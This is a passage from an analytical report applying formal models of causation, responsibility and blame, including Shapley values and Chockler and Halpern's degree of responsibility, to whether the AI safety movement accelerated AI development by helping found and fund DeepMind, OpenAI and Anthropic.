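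The law also has a rule about later actors who intervene. Suppose A drops a lighted cigarette near a forest, and B deliberately pours oil on the dying flames. Hart and Honoré held that only B caused the forest fire. Chockler and Halpern count A as a cause too if B would not have started a fire without seeing A's. The early writers on AI risk could use Hart and Honoré's view as a defence, since other people chose to found the companies. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule, it protects the first actor only if the later one acted from a motive that the first did not supply, and OpenAI's founders took part of their motive from the movement. The later actor must also have been highly culpable, and whether the founders were is disputed.

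### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined causation so that anyone who writes down a model of a situation can work out mechanically what caused what. Their definition keeps the "but for" comparison but allows it to be made in an altered version of events.

The model consists of variables and equations. In the bottle example, the variables record whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, whether each rock hits, and whether the bottle breaks. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit. The bottle breaks if either rock hits. An act is then a cause of an outcome if it meets four conditions:

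1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. Some change to variables off the route from the act to the outcome, or none, makes the act decisive: with the act the outcome happens, and without it the outcome doesn't.
3. With that change and the act both in place, the outcome still happens if we put any of the variables on the route back to the values they really had.
4. The act has no superfluous parts, so "throwing a rock and sneezing" is not a cause of the bottle breaking.

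When we stop Billy from throwing, the bottle breaks if Suzy throws and survives if she doesn't, so she is a cause. When we stop Suzy from throwing, the bottle likewise breaks only if Billy throws, so he meets condition 2. But his rock never actually hit the bottle. When we restore that fact, as condition 3 requires, the bottle survives even though he throws, so he is not a cause. This result depends on the model. If its only variables are who threw and whether the bottle broke, nothing distinguishes Suzy from Billy, and both are causes.

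In the siege, each marksman's shot would have been decisive if the other two had held their fire. The barrister's aiming the gun was also a cause of his death, since nobody would have fired otherwise. When we test whether aiming the gun was a cause, we cannot imagine that the marksmen held their fire, because it led to his death through their shots.

Under this definition, a person who could have prevented a harm and didn't can be a cause of it, but a person who could have helped to bring about a result and didn't is not a cause of that result. Suppose a second person could have introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel but didn't. She has a Shapley value of a sixth, but she is not a cause of his investment, because changing her behaviour would not have prevented it in any version of events. Someone who releases a copy of GPT-2 a year late, after others have done all the damage, is not a cause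 either, like Billy, provided the model includes a variable for whose release did the damage.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of a cause. Lagnado and colleagues report that people judge causation differently in some pairs of cases with the same structure, and that no fix is universally accepted. They also cite Clark Glymour and his co-authors, who complain that theorists test their definitions on a tiny sample of the possible structures. When Glymour's group added variables to simple models, they found new problems and cases where rival versions of the definition disagreed.

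### The degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern turned this yes-or-no definition into a measure. If *k* is the fewest other changes needed before the actor becomes decisive, then

*Degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k)*

and an actor who is not a cause has a degree of zero. They illustrate it with a vote among 11 people. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single vote is decisive. But if five of the other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6 to 5, and any remaining vote for the winner would have settled it. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the real vote was 6 to 5, *k* is 0 for the winner's six supporters, each of whom has a degree of 1, and the five losing voters have a degree of 0. With a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter's degree falls to 1/501.

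Each marksman in the siege has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, while the barrister has a degree of 1 for his own death. Suzy's degree is less certain. It is 1/2 if we have to stop Billy from throwing to make her decisive. It is 1 if we may instead suppose that Billy throws and misses, which requires no change because his rock did miss. Chockler and Halpern let the modeller rule out that supposition as unreasonable, since Billy's aim was perfect.

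The measure is easiest to understand as a test of how many backups a result had. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check how well a system tolerates faults. A component with a degree of 1 is one whose failure alone would change the result. A degree of 1/3 means that the system can survive two failures at once. They admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. (Their degree of blame, a separate measure, also takes account of what the actor knew.)

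The table compares this measure with the two earlier methods and with a rival measure by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. The outcome in each case counts as 1, and the voting figures are calculated with the losing side's votes held fixed.

| Case | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility | Braham and van Hees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House fire: the crew | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 3/5 |
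| House fire: each caller | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Each of two piano carriers | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each winning voter, 11 to 0 | 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Each winning voter, 6 to 5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Each winning voter, 100 to 99 | 1 | 1/100 | 1 | 1/100 |

Degrees of responsibility agree with counterfactual impact whenever an actor was decisive, but they also give some responsibility to causes that had backups. They need not add up to one, and the total is 2 for the fire and 6 for the 6-to-5 vote. Jointly necessary actors each get full responsibility, however many there are. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman defends this view for moral responsibility, since a person can be fully responsible for something without being solely responsible for it.

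The degree of responsibility also doesn't depend on the size of the outcome. If ten people release GPT-2 at the same moment, each has a degree of 1/10, whether the damage is 10 million units or ten. To compare acceleration with safety gains, someone would have to multiply each degree by the size of the result. That would credit each of the six voters with the entire value of the election, the double counting that led Sempere to the Shapley value. The degree of responsibility can't replace either earlier method in the subtraction *G* − *cA*, because it doesn't measure amounts.

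Chockler and Halpern raise most of the main objections themselves. A lone voter who wins an election 1 to 0 has the same degree of responsibility as each of the hundred who win 100 to 99, though the hundred might fairly feel they share responsibility. Halpern was already working with Itzhak Gilboa on a definition that used the Shapley value to tell these cases apart. The degree also depends on how the modeller divides up the actors. In a unanimous vote of 11, representing ten of the voters with one variable raises the remaining voter's degree from 1/6 to 1/2.

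In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. They put each person's degree of responsibility at 1/2, but this seems to be a slip. The porch would have stood if either load had been missing, so by their definition each person has a degree of 1. They suggest weighting people by the size of their loads so that the first bears more responsibility, but both degrees would still be 1, because nobody else's load has to change to make either person decisive.

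Degrees of responsibility don't match how tort law treats overdetermined harm. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it, Suzy and Billy each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But American courts don't usually reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because another also caused the injury. If Billy has no money, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

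### Does causation come in degrees?

Braham and van Hees, in *Degrees of Causation* (2009), use the NESS test to count how often each person's act is a necessary element of a sufficient set, then divide that count by the total for everyone. In the house fire, the crew is necessary to three sufficient sets: the crew with Nora, the crew with Omar, and all three together. Nora and Omar are each necessary to one. The counts add up to five, so the crew's share is three fifths and each caller's is one fifth.

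These shares add up to one, as Shapley values would, but the Shapley value weights each set by the number of joining orders in which it matters, while this method weights every set equally. The shares also depend on which sets we count. If we counted only sets with no spare members, the crew would get a half and each caller a quarter. The NESS test doesn't settle which count is right, since both identify the same three causes.

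The main advantage of Braham and van Hees's measure over Chockler and Halpern's is that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people become necessary. Each of two piano carriers gets a half, and each of ten would get a tenth. Critics of the movement will probably prefer Chockler and Halpern's measure because a necessary actor can't reduce its responsibility by pointing to the others, while the movement's defenders have an obvious reason to prefer Braham and van Hees's.

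Neither measure depends on how much each person contributed. Suppose three shareholders with 50%, 49% and 1% of a company all vote for a motion that needs more than half the shares. The motion needs the largest shareholder and at least one of the others, so the structure is the same as in the fire. The holders of 49% and 1% therefore get equal shares from Braham and van Hees, and equal degrees from Chockler and Halpern. Someone who says that Open Philanthropy was a fifth of the cause because it provided a fifth of OpenAI's donations is using neither measure.

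Carolina Sartorio argues in *More of a Cause?* (2020) that causation does not come in degrees, which would leave no degree of causation to measure. She is writing about war, where some writers hold that a person who contributes more to an unjust threat is liable to suffer more harm in defence against it. Alexander Kaiserman takes the milder view that several things cause an outcome together, and that their contributions to causing it come in degrees.

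The garbage on the porch gives one reason to doubt that causation comes in degrees. One person brought nine times as much garbage as the other, but the collapse needed both loads, and it is hard to say how one necessary load could be more necessary than another. A sceptic can say that the larger load was more garbage but not more of a cause, and can say the same about money, staff or computing power. On this view, "the movement was 5% of the cause of GPT-3" doesn't describe a fact about causation, although 5% might still be the movement's fair share of the credit or blame.

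Some legal rules seem to assume, contrary to the sceptics, that causation comes in degrees. When several people cause a harm, courts may divide the damages partly by the "strength of causal connection", which matters most where liability doesn't depend on fault. Criminal law sometimes lets a defendant who merely hastened a harm that was about to happen plead that the act avoided a greater evil, as if hastening a harm were a lesser way of causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this use of degrees puzzling. The defence would suit people who think the movement only brought forward something that was coming anyway, but a court's acceptance of a defence is weak evidence about the nature of causation.

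### How people divide responsibility

Psychologists have tested which of these ideas people use. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, showed 21 people two penalty kicks where the goalkeeper dived the wrong way. One shot was so well placed that he couldn't have saved it even if he had dived the right way. Fourteen people blamed him more for missing the easier shot, seven blamed him equally for both, and nobody blamed him more for the impossible one. So most of them cared whether a different choice would have changed the result.

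People also care about order. In an earlier experiment that Gerstenberg and Lagnado describe, Jones and Cooper each toss a coin and win $1,000 apiece if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails. 92% of people said Jones would blame Cooper more than Cooper would blame Jones. Yet the result depended equally on both tosses, and the Shapley value would divide responsibility equally. If people judge histories of technology the same way, they will tend to blame whoever acted last, which favours the early writers over the companies.

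In an earlier team-game experiment, Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked people in imaginary teams of four to count the triangles in a complicated figure, then rate each member's responsibility for the team's win or loss. Chockler and Halpern's measure fitted the ratings better than a plain "but for" test. But people also gave more blame to players whose guesses were further from the correct count, even when the extra error made no difference to the result.

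In a later experiment by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, four players each had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times before time ran out. In one version, the team won only if C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did too. When A failed and the team lost, people blamed A less if B had succeeded than if C had, even though three players failed in both cases. So people weren't simply dividing blame by the number of players who failed. The result fits Chockler and Halpern's measure, under which A is less responsible for the loss if B succeeded.

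The result doesn't rule out a more careful way of dividing blame. The Shapley value of A's failure is zero if B succeeded and a sixth if C did, and people ranked the two cases in the same order. When all four players failed, people blamed C and D more than A and B. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives all four a third, so the researchers had to extend it by also counting the different ways in which a player could become decisive. The Shapley value needs no extension, since it gives C and D five twelfths each and A and B one twelfth each. The study didn't test the Shapley value, and matching people's order in a few cases is modest evidence, but it weakens the suggestion that people don't think in terms of shares of a fixed total.

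Lagnado and colleagues' new experiment tested whether people also consider how important a player looked before anyone acted. They showed 40 people recruited online teams of different sizes playing the dot game under different rules. Participants first rated how critical player A was to each team, then saw the results and rated how responsible A was for them. The responsibility ratings covered nine sets of situations, chosen so that sometimes only A's importance varied, and sometimes only how close A had come to being decisive.

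A simple rule predicted the first ratings very well, with a correlation of 0.97. It gives full importance to a player whose success the team needs, and divides importance equally among players who can stand in for one another. Predictions based on each player's chance of being decisive did much worse, with a correlation of 0.62. They treat a team in which everyone must succeed like a team in which one success is enough, but people see these as very different.

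Both factors affected how responsible people thought A was. When the rules stayed the same, A's average rating was 48 if two other results had to change before A became decisive, and 58 if one did. It was 82 and 90 in two situations where A was already decisive. When the degree of responsibility stayed the same, making A's success more important beforehand raised the rating from 31 to 54 in one pair of situations and from 25 to 66 in another.

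People sometimes gave more weight to importance than to decisiveness. Suppose four players all fail. If one success would have been enough, each failure was decisive and each player has a degree of responsibility of 1. If all four had to succeed, no single failure was decisive and each player has a degree of 1/4. Yet people held player A more responsible in the second case. The Shapley value doesn't explain this either, because it gives each player a quarter in both cases. Lagnado and colleagues compare this result to the finding that bystanders feel less responsible for helping a victim when others could help instead.

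Across all the situations, the degree of responsibility correlated with the ratings at 0.77, the importance rule at 0.67, and a weighted combination of the two at 0.90. Combining importance with a plain "but for" test did almost as well, at 0.89, because the two measures of decisiveness made very similar predictions for these games. The better evidence for Chockler and Halpern's version is that a player two changes away from being decisive received a rating of 48, although a plain "but for" test assigns that player no responsibility.

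The results describe how forty people judged an online game. Those judgments could be wrong, so they don't establish who deserves credit for a change in the history of technology. All the players also had the same aim and acted independently, whereas Amodei, Altman and Microsoft had different aims and influenced one another. If the result carries over, people will hold the movement more responsible when they think it was irreplaceable from the start, even if they accept that others would in fact have filled the gap.

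Everyone in these experiments knew the rules, so nobody could dispute how the players' results combined, which is often the main disagreement in real disputes. Lagnado and colleagues suspect that people are good at constructing causal models that favour their own side, but they had not tested this. Their suspicion is close to Ngo's complaint about convenient imagined histories.

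## Blame and what the actors knew

In an example from Chockler and Halpern, a doctor gives a patient a drug, and the patient dies because the drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of responsibility for the death may well be 1, but few people would blame him if he had no way of knowing about the danger. Counterfactual impact and the Shapley value don't determine blame either, since neither depends on what anyone believed at the time.

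Blame depends on what a person could foresee, what else they could have done, and what they would have had to give up to do it. If the movement brought AI forward by two years with no reason to expect that effect, it may deserve less blame than if it had knowingly brought AI forward by two months.

### Expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility that the actor should have expected before acting:

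*Degree of blame = the sum, over every situation the actor thought possible, of (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in it)*

The situations can differ in their facts, such as whether the patient has high blood pressure, or in how the world works, such as whether the drug is harmful.

For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. They know that exactly one rifle holds a live bullet, but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks the live bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who fired the live bullet but was certain he had a blank would have a degree of blame of 0.

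The same calculation applies to a hypothetical organiser who can introduce a founder to an investor. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the investment depends on her alone and the company then speeds up AI, which would make her degree of responsibility 1. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the company speeds up AI but somebody else is making the same introduction at the same time, which would make her degree 1/2. In the remaining 50% of cases the company fails and her degree is 0. Her degree of blame for the acceleration is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.35.

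If this calculation uses only what the doctor really believed, ignorance reduces her blame. A lawyer could argue that she should have known the drug's danger, which the medical literature described, and should have checked the patient's blood pressure. According to Chockler and Halpern, who cite Hart and Honoré, different legal theories have used what the actor believed beforehand, what it should have believed beforehand, and what it believed afterwards. Using later beliefs usually makes people look worse, because a doctor whose patient has died will think it more likely that the drug was the cause. Anyone who judges the movement after ChatGPT also has the benefit of hindsight.

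### What else the actor could have done

The degree of blame leaves out alternatives and intentions. Chockler and Halpern say that President Truman was partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that deciding whether he acted wrongly would require looking at his other options. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare an act directly with its alternatives:

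*Degree of blameworthiness = (chance of the outcome with the act − chance with the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N*

If the alternative would have made the outcome more likely, the result is zero. If there are several alternatives, the highest result counts. Whoever is judging has to choose *N*, which must be larger than any of the costs. The larger *N* is, the less cost reduces the blame.

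If the organiser makes the introduction, the chance that the company speeds up AI is 50%. If she doesn't, it is 30%, because the other person's introduction would still work. Her blameworthiness is the difference, 0.2. If she would lose a friendship by refusing, and she values that friendship at 2 on a scale where *N* is 10, her blameworthiness falls to 0.16. Her degree of blame was higher because it included a responsibility of one half in the cases where somebody else was making the same introduction.

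Costs excuse some people in the movement more than others. A foundation that declines to make a grant loses little, but a researcher who publicly criticises his employer may lose his job. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says he can find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from Christiano's years there, although Christiano reportedly opposed scaling inside the company. Ngo accepts that most people don't criticise their employers in public, but he expects more from the leader of an influential movement, which amounts to choosing a large *N* in the formula.

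Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count burdens such as effort, danger and emotional strain as costs, but not the good that an act does elsewhere. By their measure, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death, though he meant only to save the five. Similarly, the movement's safety gains would not lower its blameworthiness for acceleration, but they would matter when deciding whether its actions were right overall.

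The formula gives a strange result when everyone is sure that somebody else will act. Suppose each member of a firing squad, all with live bullets, is certain that the others will shoot. None of them thinks that refusing would make the prisoner any more likely to live, so all of them have a blameworthiness of zero. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds this unacceptable. Under his definition, a person who controls an act is responsible for an outcome if the act caused it and the person believed that some alternative would have done one of two things:

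- made the outcome less likely, or
- left the outcome just as likely, but made the person less likely to be a cause of it.

Under Beckers's definition, each marksman is responsible because he could have refused to take part in the killing. The excuse Ngo suspects the ChatGPT team of using therefore fails. Even if OpenAI's staff were certain a rival would release a similar chatbot on the same day, they could have chosen not to release ChatGPT.

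However, not being a cause of harm matters less than making the harm less likely. Beckers describes a bomb wired so that when an assassin turns on his switch, the chance of an explosion rises from 60% to 100%, while the chance that he counts as a cause of it falls from 60% to 40%. He is still responsible for the explosion, because he made it more likely. A researcher who resigned from an AI company to avoid being part of the problem could likewise be responsible for an accident if she knew that her departure would make one more likely.

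Beckers holds that blame and praise both require responsibility, but that responsibility alone doesn't justify either. Which one is deserved also depends on whether the outcome was good or bad, whether it prevented something worse, and what had to be given up to act. A company might be responsible for starting a race and still deserve little blame if its rivals would have run a more dangerous one.

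### What people could foresee, and when

A warning increases the blame only for what people did after it appeared. Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on 17 December 2015, days after OpenAI was announced. He described a race between a careful developer, who spends years testing, and a careless one, who doesn't. In his account, the careless developer wins if they start level, and publishing the careful one's research removes its head start. Alexander was puzzled because some of OpenAI's backers had read Bostrom and took the danger seriously. He had heard that competition between AI teams was intensifying, and wrote that there had always been a "lurking fear" of this.

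Alexander's essay came too late to influence the founding of OpenAI, but it appeared more than a year before Open Philanthropy's grant in 2017. People in the movement would have found it hard to miss, since the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, republished it on its site. OpenAI's leaders also knew the argument. In an email to Musk in January 2016, Sutskever accepted that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous developer. He proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI.

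But Alexander objected to openness and racing, and didn't argue that writing about the danger, or recruiting people to work on it, would speed up AI. Even on openness, people who took the risk seriously disagreed. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, thought more openness would mostly be good for society in the short term, but called its longer-term effects complex. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the AI safety community and thought people were right to fear a concentration of power over AGI. A careful person who had read the warnings could still have supported OpenAI at that time.

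Ben Hoffman came closer to the present accusation in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which he wrote just after Open Philanthropy's grant. In his account, Yudkowsky and Bostrom's arguments persuaded Musk that AI was dangerous. Musk first hoped a Mars colony would be a refuge, but Hassabis told him AI would follow people there, so Musk co-founded OpenAI. DeepMind then had a close competitor and less time to check its work. Hoffman had asked many people concerned about AI risk, and none would say they personally thought OpenAI, as originally conceived, was a good idea.

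Hoffman's warning was conditional, and he thought it more likely that OpenAI and DeepMind were not working on anything highly relevant to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would do harm by drawing money, attention and talented people away from long-term safety research. One commenter, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, said that existing models struggled to understand text and that nobody there could imagine them suddenly becoming a general intelligence. Someone who agreed with Hoffman in 2017 would therefore have put the chance of serious acceleration below a half, but well above zero.

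People who expected language models to keep improving with scale had much more reason to foresee acceleration. According to Ngo, Amodei argued for this view in a long, unpublished document around 2018, and in 2019 Jan Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, argued that AGI might be about six years away. When Amodei pushed for a larger GPT-3, his beliefs implied that success would bring AGI closer. A colleague who supported the same plan but expected a modest result would have a lower degree of blame. Being right about the technology therefore increases a person's blame for acceleration, which seems harsh but reflects what they knew when they acted.

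Those who expected acceleration might still deny that they expected harm. If they sincerely believed, with good reason, that early progress slows later progress, they could foresee earlier AI without foreseeing a greater risk of catastrophe. Ngo allows that some of the arguments may have been sound at the time, but thinks people were mostly finding reasons for what they already wanted to do. He recalls people at DeepMind defending work on language models as safer than reinforcement learning, and points out that safety researchers at all three leading companies then added reinforcement learning to their language models. He takes this as evidence of insincerity. But they may have considered a little reinforcement learning from human preferences much safer than training agents from scratch, so the evidence is weaker than he suggests.

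After the movement's main period, the warnings became more specific and applied mostly to company staff. Adam Shimi asked in August 2020 whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase the risk. In 2021 Beth Barnes predicted that safety researchers would cause quite a bit of acceleration, according to someone who later recalled the prediction and thought it had proved accurate. Also in 2021, others in the field argued that explaining why AGI might come soon was riskier than just saying so, because most AI companies still didn't take scaling seriously. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, wrote a partial defence of OpenAI before ChatGPT was released, so the accusation was already familiar by then.

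Ngo says there were very few other public discussions of the question before ChatGPT. While writing his history, he discovered that he had strongly downvoted Shimi's post, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. If many people behaved this way, the movement can't fully excuse itself by saying that nobody had told it. It would resemble the doctor who didn't read the literature, but some of its members would also have discouraged people from writing that literature. However, this evidence is Ngo's recollection of a single vote, and he is unusually hard on his past self.

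### The free choices of founders and investors

Hassabis, Musk, Altman and others, not Yudkowsky and Bostrom, decided to found DeepMind and OpenAI, and Thiel and Microsoft decided to fund them. Hart and Honoré's rule about later actors, under which only the man who poured oil caused the forest fire, applies when the later actor intended the harm.

Hart and Honoré's rule protects the early writers better from blame for accelerating AI than from blame for a catastrophe. The founders intended to build advanced AI, so their choice might break the causal link between the writers and acceleration. None of them intended a catastrophe, so the rule wouldn't clearly protect the writers if one happened. The writers also supplied part of the founders' motive, which weakens the protection. Hart and Honoré distinguished persuading someone from merely doing something that the person later uses, and a persuader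 can share responsibility for what the other person then does. But the writers urged people to solve the safety problem before making AI more powerful, whereas Musk co-founded a company that tried to do both at once.

Critics can reply that a later person's choice doesn't break the causal link if the earlier person should have foreseen it. In an English case from 1948, a decorator went out to buy wallpaper and left his client's house unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole some jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the court held the decorator liable because theft was what locking the door would have prevented. The same reasoning applies strongly to anyone who introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. The purpose of such an introduction was to give him the chance to invest, and the founders wanted to build AGI.

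It applies less strongly to the writers, but they can't say that the founders' response was unimaginable. As Ngo understands it, Yudkowsky's institute justified trying to build AGI itself on the grounds that the kind of AI others were likely to build probably couldn't be made safe. If the institute concluded from its own arguments that it should try to build AGI, it should have expected some readers to conclude the same about themselves.

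Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula can treat a later person's choice like any other uncertain event, so it needs no special rule for free choices. Suppose a writer in 2005 should have thought there was a 5% chance that his essays would lead a rich reader to start an AGI company that brought AI forward, and no chance of this happening otherwise. His blameworthiness for it is at most 0.05. Someone who made an introduction, expecting a 50% chance that it would lead to an investment and no chance of the investment without it, could have blameworthiness of up to 0.5 for the investment. Later choices therefore reduce the blame of the people who came before, more so when those choices were harder to foresee, but not necessarily to zero. The founders' own blame stays the same.

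Responsibility also depends on what the later person did. In one of Beckers's examples, A loads a gun for B, expecting B to shoot a prisoner, but B doesn't shoot and C kills the prisoner with his own gun. Beckers says A is not responsible for the death, even if A was convinced that B would shoot. Similarly, if someone urged a company to race and the company refused, that person would not be responsible for a race that other companies started, however bad the advice was.

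Blaming people for every foreseeable reaction to what they say would discourage useful warnings, since anyone who publicises a danger also informs those who might exploit it. The writers' main alternative was to say less, in which case the safety field would presumably have grown more slowly. Their blame should therefore depend on whether they could have warned people in a way that was less likely to attract builders, for example by talking less about the power that AGI would give its owners. It is uncertain how much this would have helped, because a warning about a dangerous technology has to explain why it would be powerful.

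### Praise for the safety gains

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set stricter conditions for praise than for blame. For praise, they normally compare the act only with a default, such as doing nothing, because otherwise everyone who could have shot a neighbour and didn't would deserve praise. Unlike blame, praise also requires that the person intended the good result. Roughly, someone intends a result if they would have acted differently had the act been unable to affect it.

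The growth of the safety field easily passes this test, since the movement set out to recruit and fund researchers. But any safety researchers who hastened ChatGPT's release deserve praise for the government interest that followed only if they did so partly to prompt that interest, and nobody has produced evidence that they did. They could reasonably take credit for the public warnings of spring 2023, which were meant to get governments to act.

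Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also give more praise to an act that required a sacrifice, provided that no act requiring less would have done as much good. By this standard, the movement's early members deserve more praise for working on the problem when it could damage their reputations than people who did the same work later in well-paid jobs at AI companies. One of Hoffman's commenters wrote that most machine-learning researchers regarded people who worried about superintelligence as "uneducated cranks", though another commenter disagreed.

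Praise should require the same knowledge as blame, whether or not it should also require intention. Beckers's definition of responsibility implies this, because it requires the same beliefs for good results as for bad ones. Otherwise, defenders of the early writers could credit them with unplanned benefits while excusing the acceleration as unforeseeable, and critics could blame them for the acceleration while dismissing the benefits as unplanned. If the early writers couldn't have foreseen that their essays would help to start OpenAI, they couldn't have foreseen the safety research done there either.

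## Who counts as one actor, and compared with what

Anyone applying any of these methods first has to decide which people count as a single actor and choose a baseline, the imagined course of events to compare with what really happened. No formula determines these choices, and either one can change an actor's share severalfold.

### Splitting and merging actors

In a hypothetical example from Sempere, the government of a small Indian state with 10 million inhabitants spends $60 million on vaccination and reaches 30% of them. A non-governmental organisation (NGO) then spends $100,000 on reminders, which raises the rate to 35%, or another 500,000 vaccinations. The government could have vaccinated the first 3 million people without the NGO, but the NGO could not have vaccinated anyone without the government. They therefore split only the extra 500,000 equally, so the NGO's Shapley value is 250,000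 vaccinations.

But a government can also count as many actors. Sempere supposes that delivering a vaccine takes ten public bodies, including a finance ministry, a health ministry and the state's medical department. The extra vaccinations then need eleven actors, who each get an eleventh of the credit, and the NGO's share falls to 45,454 vaccinations. The ten bodies together get about 3.45 million, up from 3.25 million when they counted as one, although the vaccination work is the same. The NGO's cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20, still far below the government's $17. If someone listed 85 necessary bodies instead of ten, the NGO would look like worse value than the government.

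The NGO's counterfactual impact is 500,000 in every version, because it depends only on the world with the NGO and the world without it. This is an advantage when people disagree about how finely to divide the other actors. It doesn't help with dividing the NGO itself, since two halves that needed each other could each have a counterfactual impact of the full 500,000.

Dividing a group into separate actors can raise or lower its combined share. It raised the government's share because all ten bodies were needed. In the house fire, either caller could have replaced the other, and the Shapley value gives them a sixth each, or a third between them. If we count them as one actor, they get a half. Counting the movement as one actor therefore makes its share smaller if its writers, funders and researchers each did something the others couldn't, and larger if they were each other's likely replacements,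 as Ngo suspects of the researchers who built the chatbots.

Sempere calculated how much this could matter for funders. He imagined 500 projects, each worth 1% less than the one before. Open Philanthropy can pay for 250 of them, and ten smaller foundations can pay for 20 each. Open Philanthropy's Shapley value is about 8% of the total. He also considered a version in which Open Philanthropy holds all the money, reasoning that it might have founded the smaller foundations itself. The same 450 projects go ahead, but Open Philanthropy's share rises to 50%, and the other half goes to the projects.

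A single actor can also be counted as many small players. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) do this to explain why a model's prediction changes when several facts about a person change, such as a loan applicant's credit history and bank account. The ordinary method treats each fact as one player and splits any joint effect equally. They divide each change into small steps, treat every step as a player, and add up the credit for each fact's steps. Suppose a project's value is Ann's effort squared times Ben's effort, and both efforts rise from 0 to 1. Ann and Ben each get half the credit if they count as two players, but Ann gets two thirds if their efforts are divided into many small steps. In heart disease data, Belahcen and Mussard found that the choice between these methods reversed the sign of cholesterol's contribution.

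The movement could likewise count as one decision to sound the alarm or as twenty years of separate essays, grants and hires. The second description is closer to what happened, but using it requires guessing what every partial version of the movement would have achieved.

### Whether company founders and staff belong

Defining the movement as the people who promoted concern about catastrophic AI risk would, taken literally, include several founders of AI companies, such as Legg, Altman and Musk. Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early paper that helped make the field more practical, and Schulman was a co-author. But few people would call Altman a member of the movement, and many would hesitate to call Musk one.

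Shared beliefs don't settle who belongs to the AI safety movement. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that when they try to answer their critics, they find "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". In *What just happened?*, Ngo judges membership roughly by people's stated motives. He counts researchers at the companies who were at least nominally working on alignment, and holds them to a higher standard because he thinks they take their effect on the world more seriously than other elite groups do. But he also thinks many of them were deceiving themselves or others about their motives. If a founder's talk of safety was insincere, there is less reason to treat his actions as the movement's own, and more reason to ask whether the movement helped him by believing it.

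Whether people count as one actor or several matters less for counterfactual impact than for the Shapley value. Suppose an essay persuades a founder to start a company, which needs both the essay and the founder. If the writer and founder count as separate actors, the writer's counterfactual impact is the whole company, because it wouldn't exist without the essay, but the writer's Shapley value is half of it. If they count as one actor, that actor gets the whole company by either method. A critic of the writer who uses the Shapley value therefore has a strong reason to group the two together, and a defender has an equally strong reason not to.

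Merging people into one actor also causes problems for any measure of blame that depends on what the actor knew. Someone who knew both Hoffman's warning about a race and Amodei's unpublished argument for scaling could have foreseen the acceleration quite clearly. But hardly anybody knew both, so treating the movement as one actor would blame its members for failing to act on knowledge that was divided among them.

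### Counting costs as broadly as benefits

In March 2026 a staff member at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) published *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which defends what this report calls field-building. A commenter replied that the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, results of field-building. The commenter wasn't sure they should count, but wrote that if they do, field-building "has probably been strongly net negative to date".

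Habryka replied that anyone who counts the costs that broadly has to count the benefits as broadly. Those would include a public record of having worried about the problem for a long time and for altruistic reasons, and being one of the few communities people turn to when they want to understand AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the acceleration, though he also found it "pretty plausible" that field-building had done net harm. The essay's author agreed with the rule and was more confident that the benefits were greater, arguing that without the movement the world would face the same risks more blindly.

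The rule rightly stops a critic from treating Anthropic as the movement's creation when adding up acceleration and as an ordinary company when adding up safety research. It also stops a defender from claiming METR while disowning OpenAI. But it doesn't say where the boundary should be. One person can count only writers and funders on both sides, another can also count founders and company staff on both sides, and they can reach opposite verdicts while both follow the rule. Counting equally broadly also doesn't mean finding equal amounts of harm and benefit. Habryka's benefits are much harder to measure than a company's revenue or the date of a model, so a careful critic could include them and still give them little weight.

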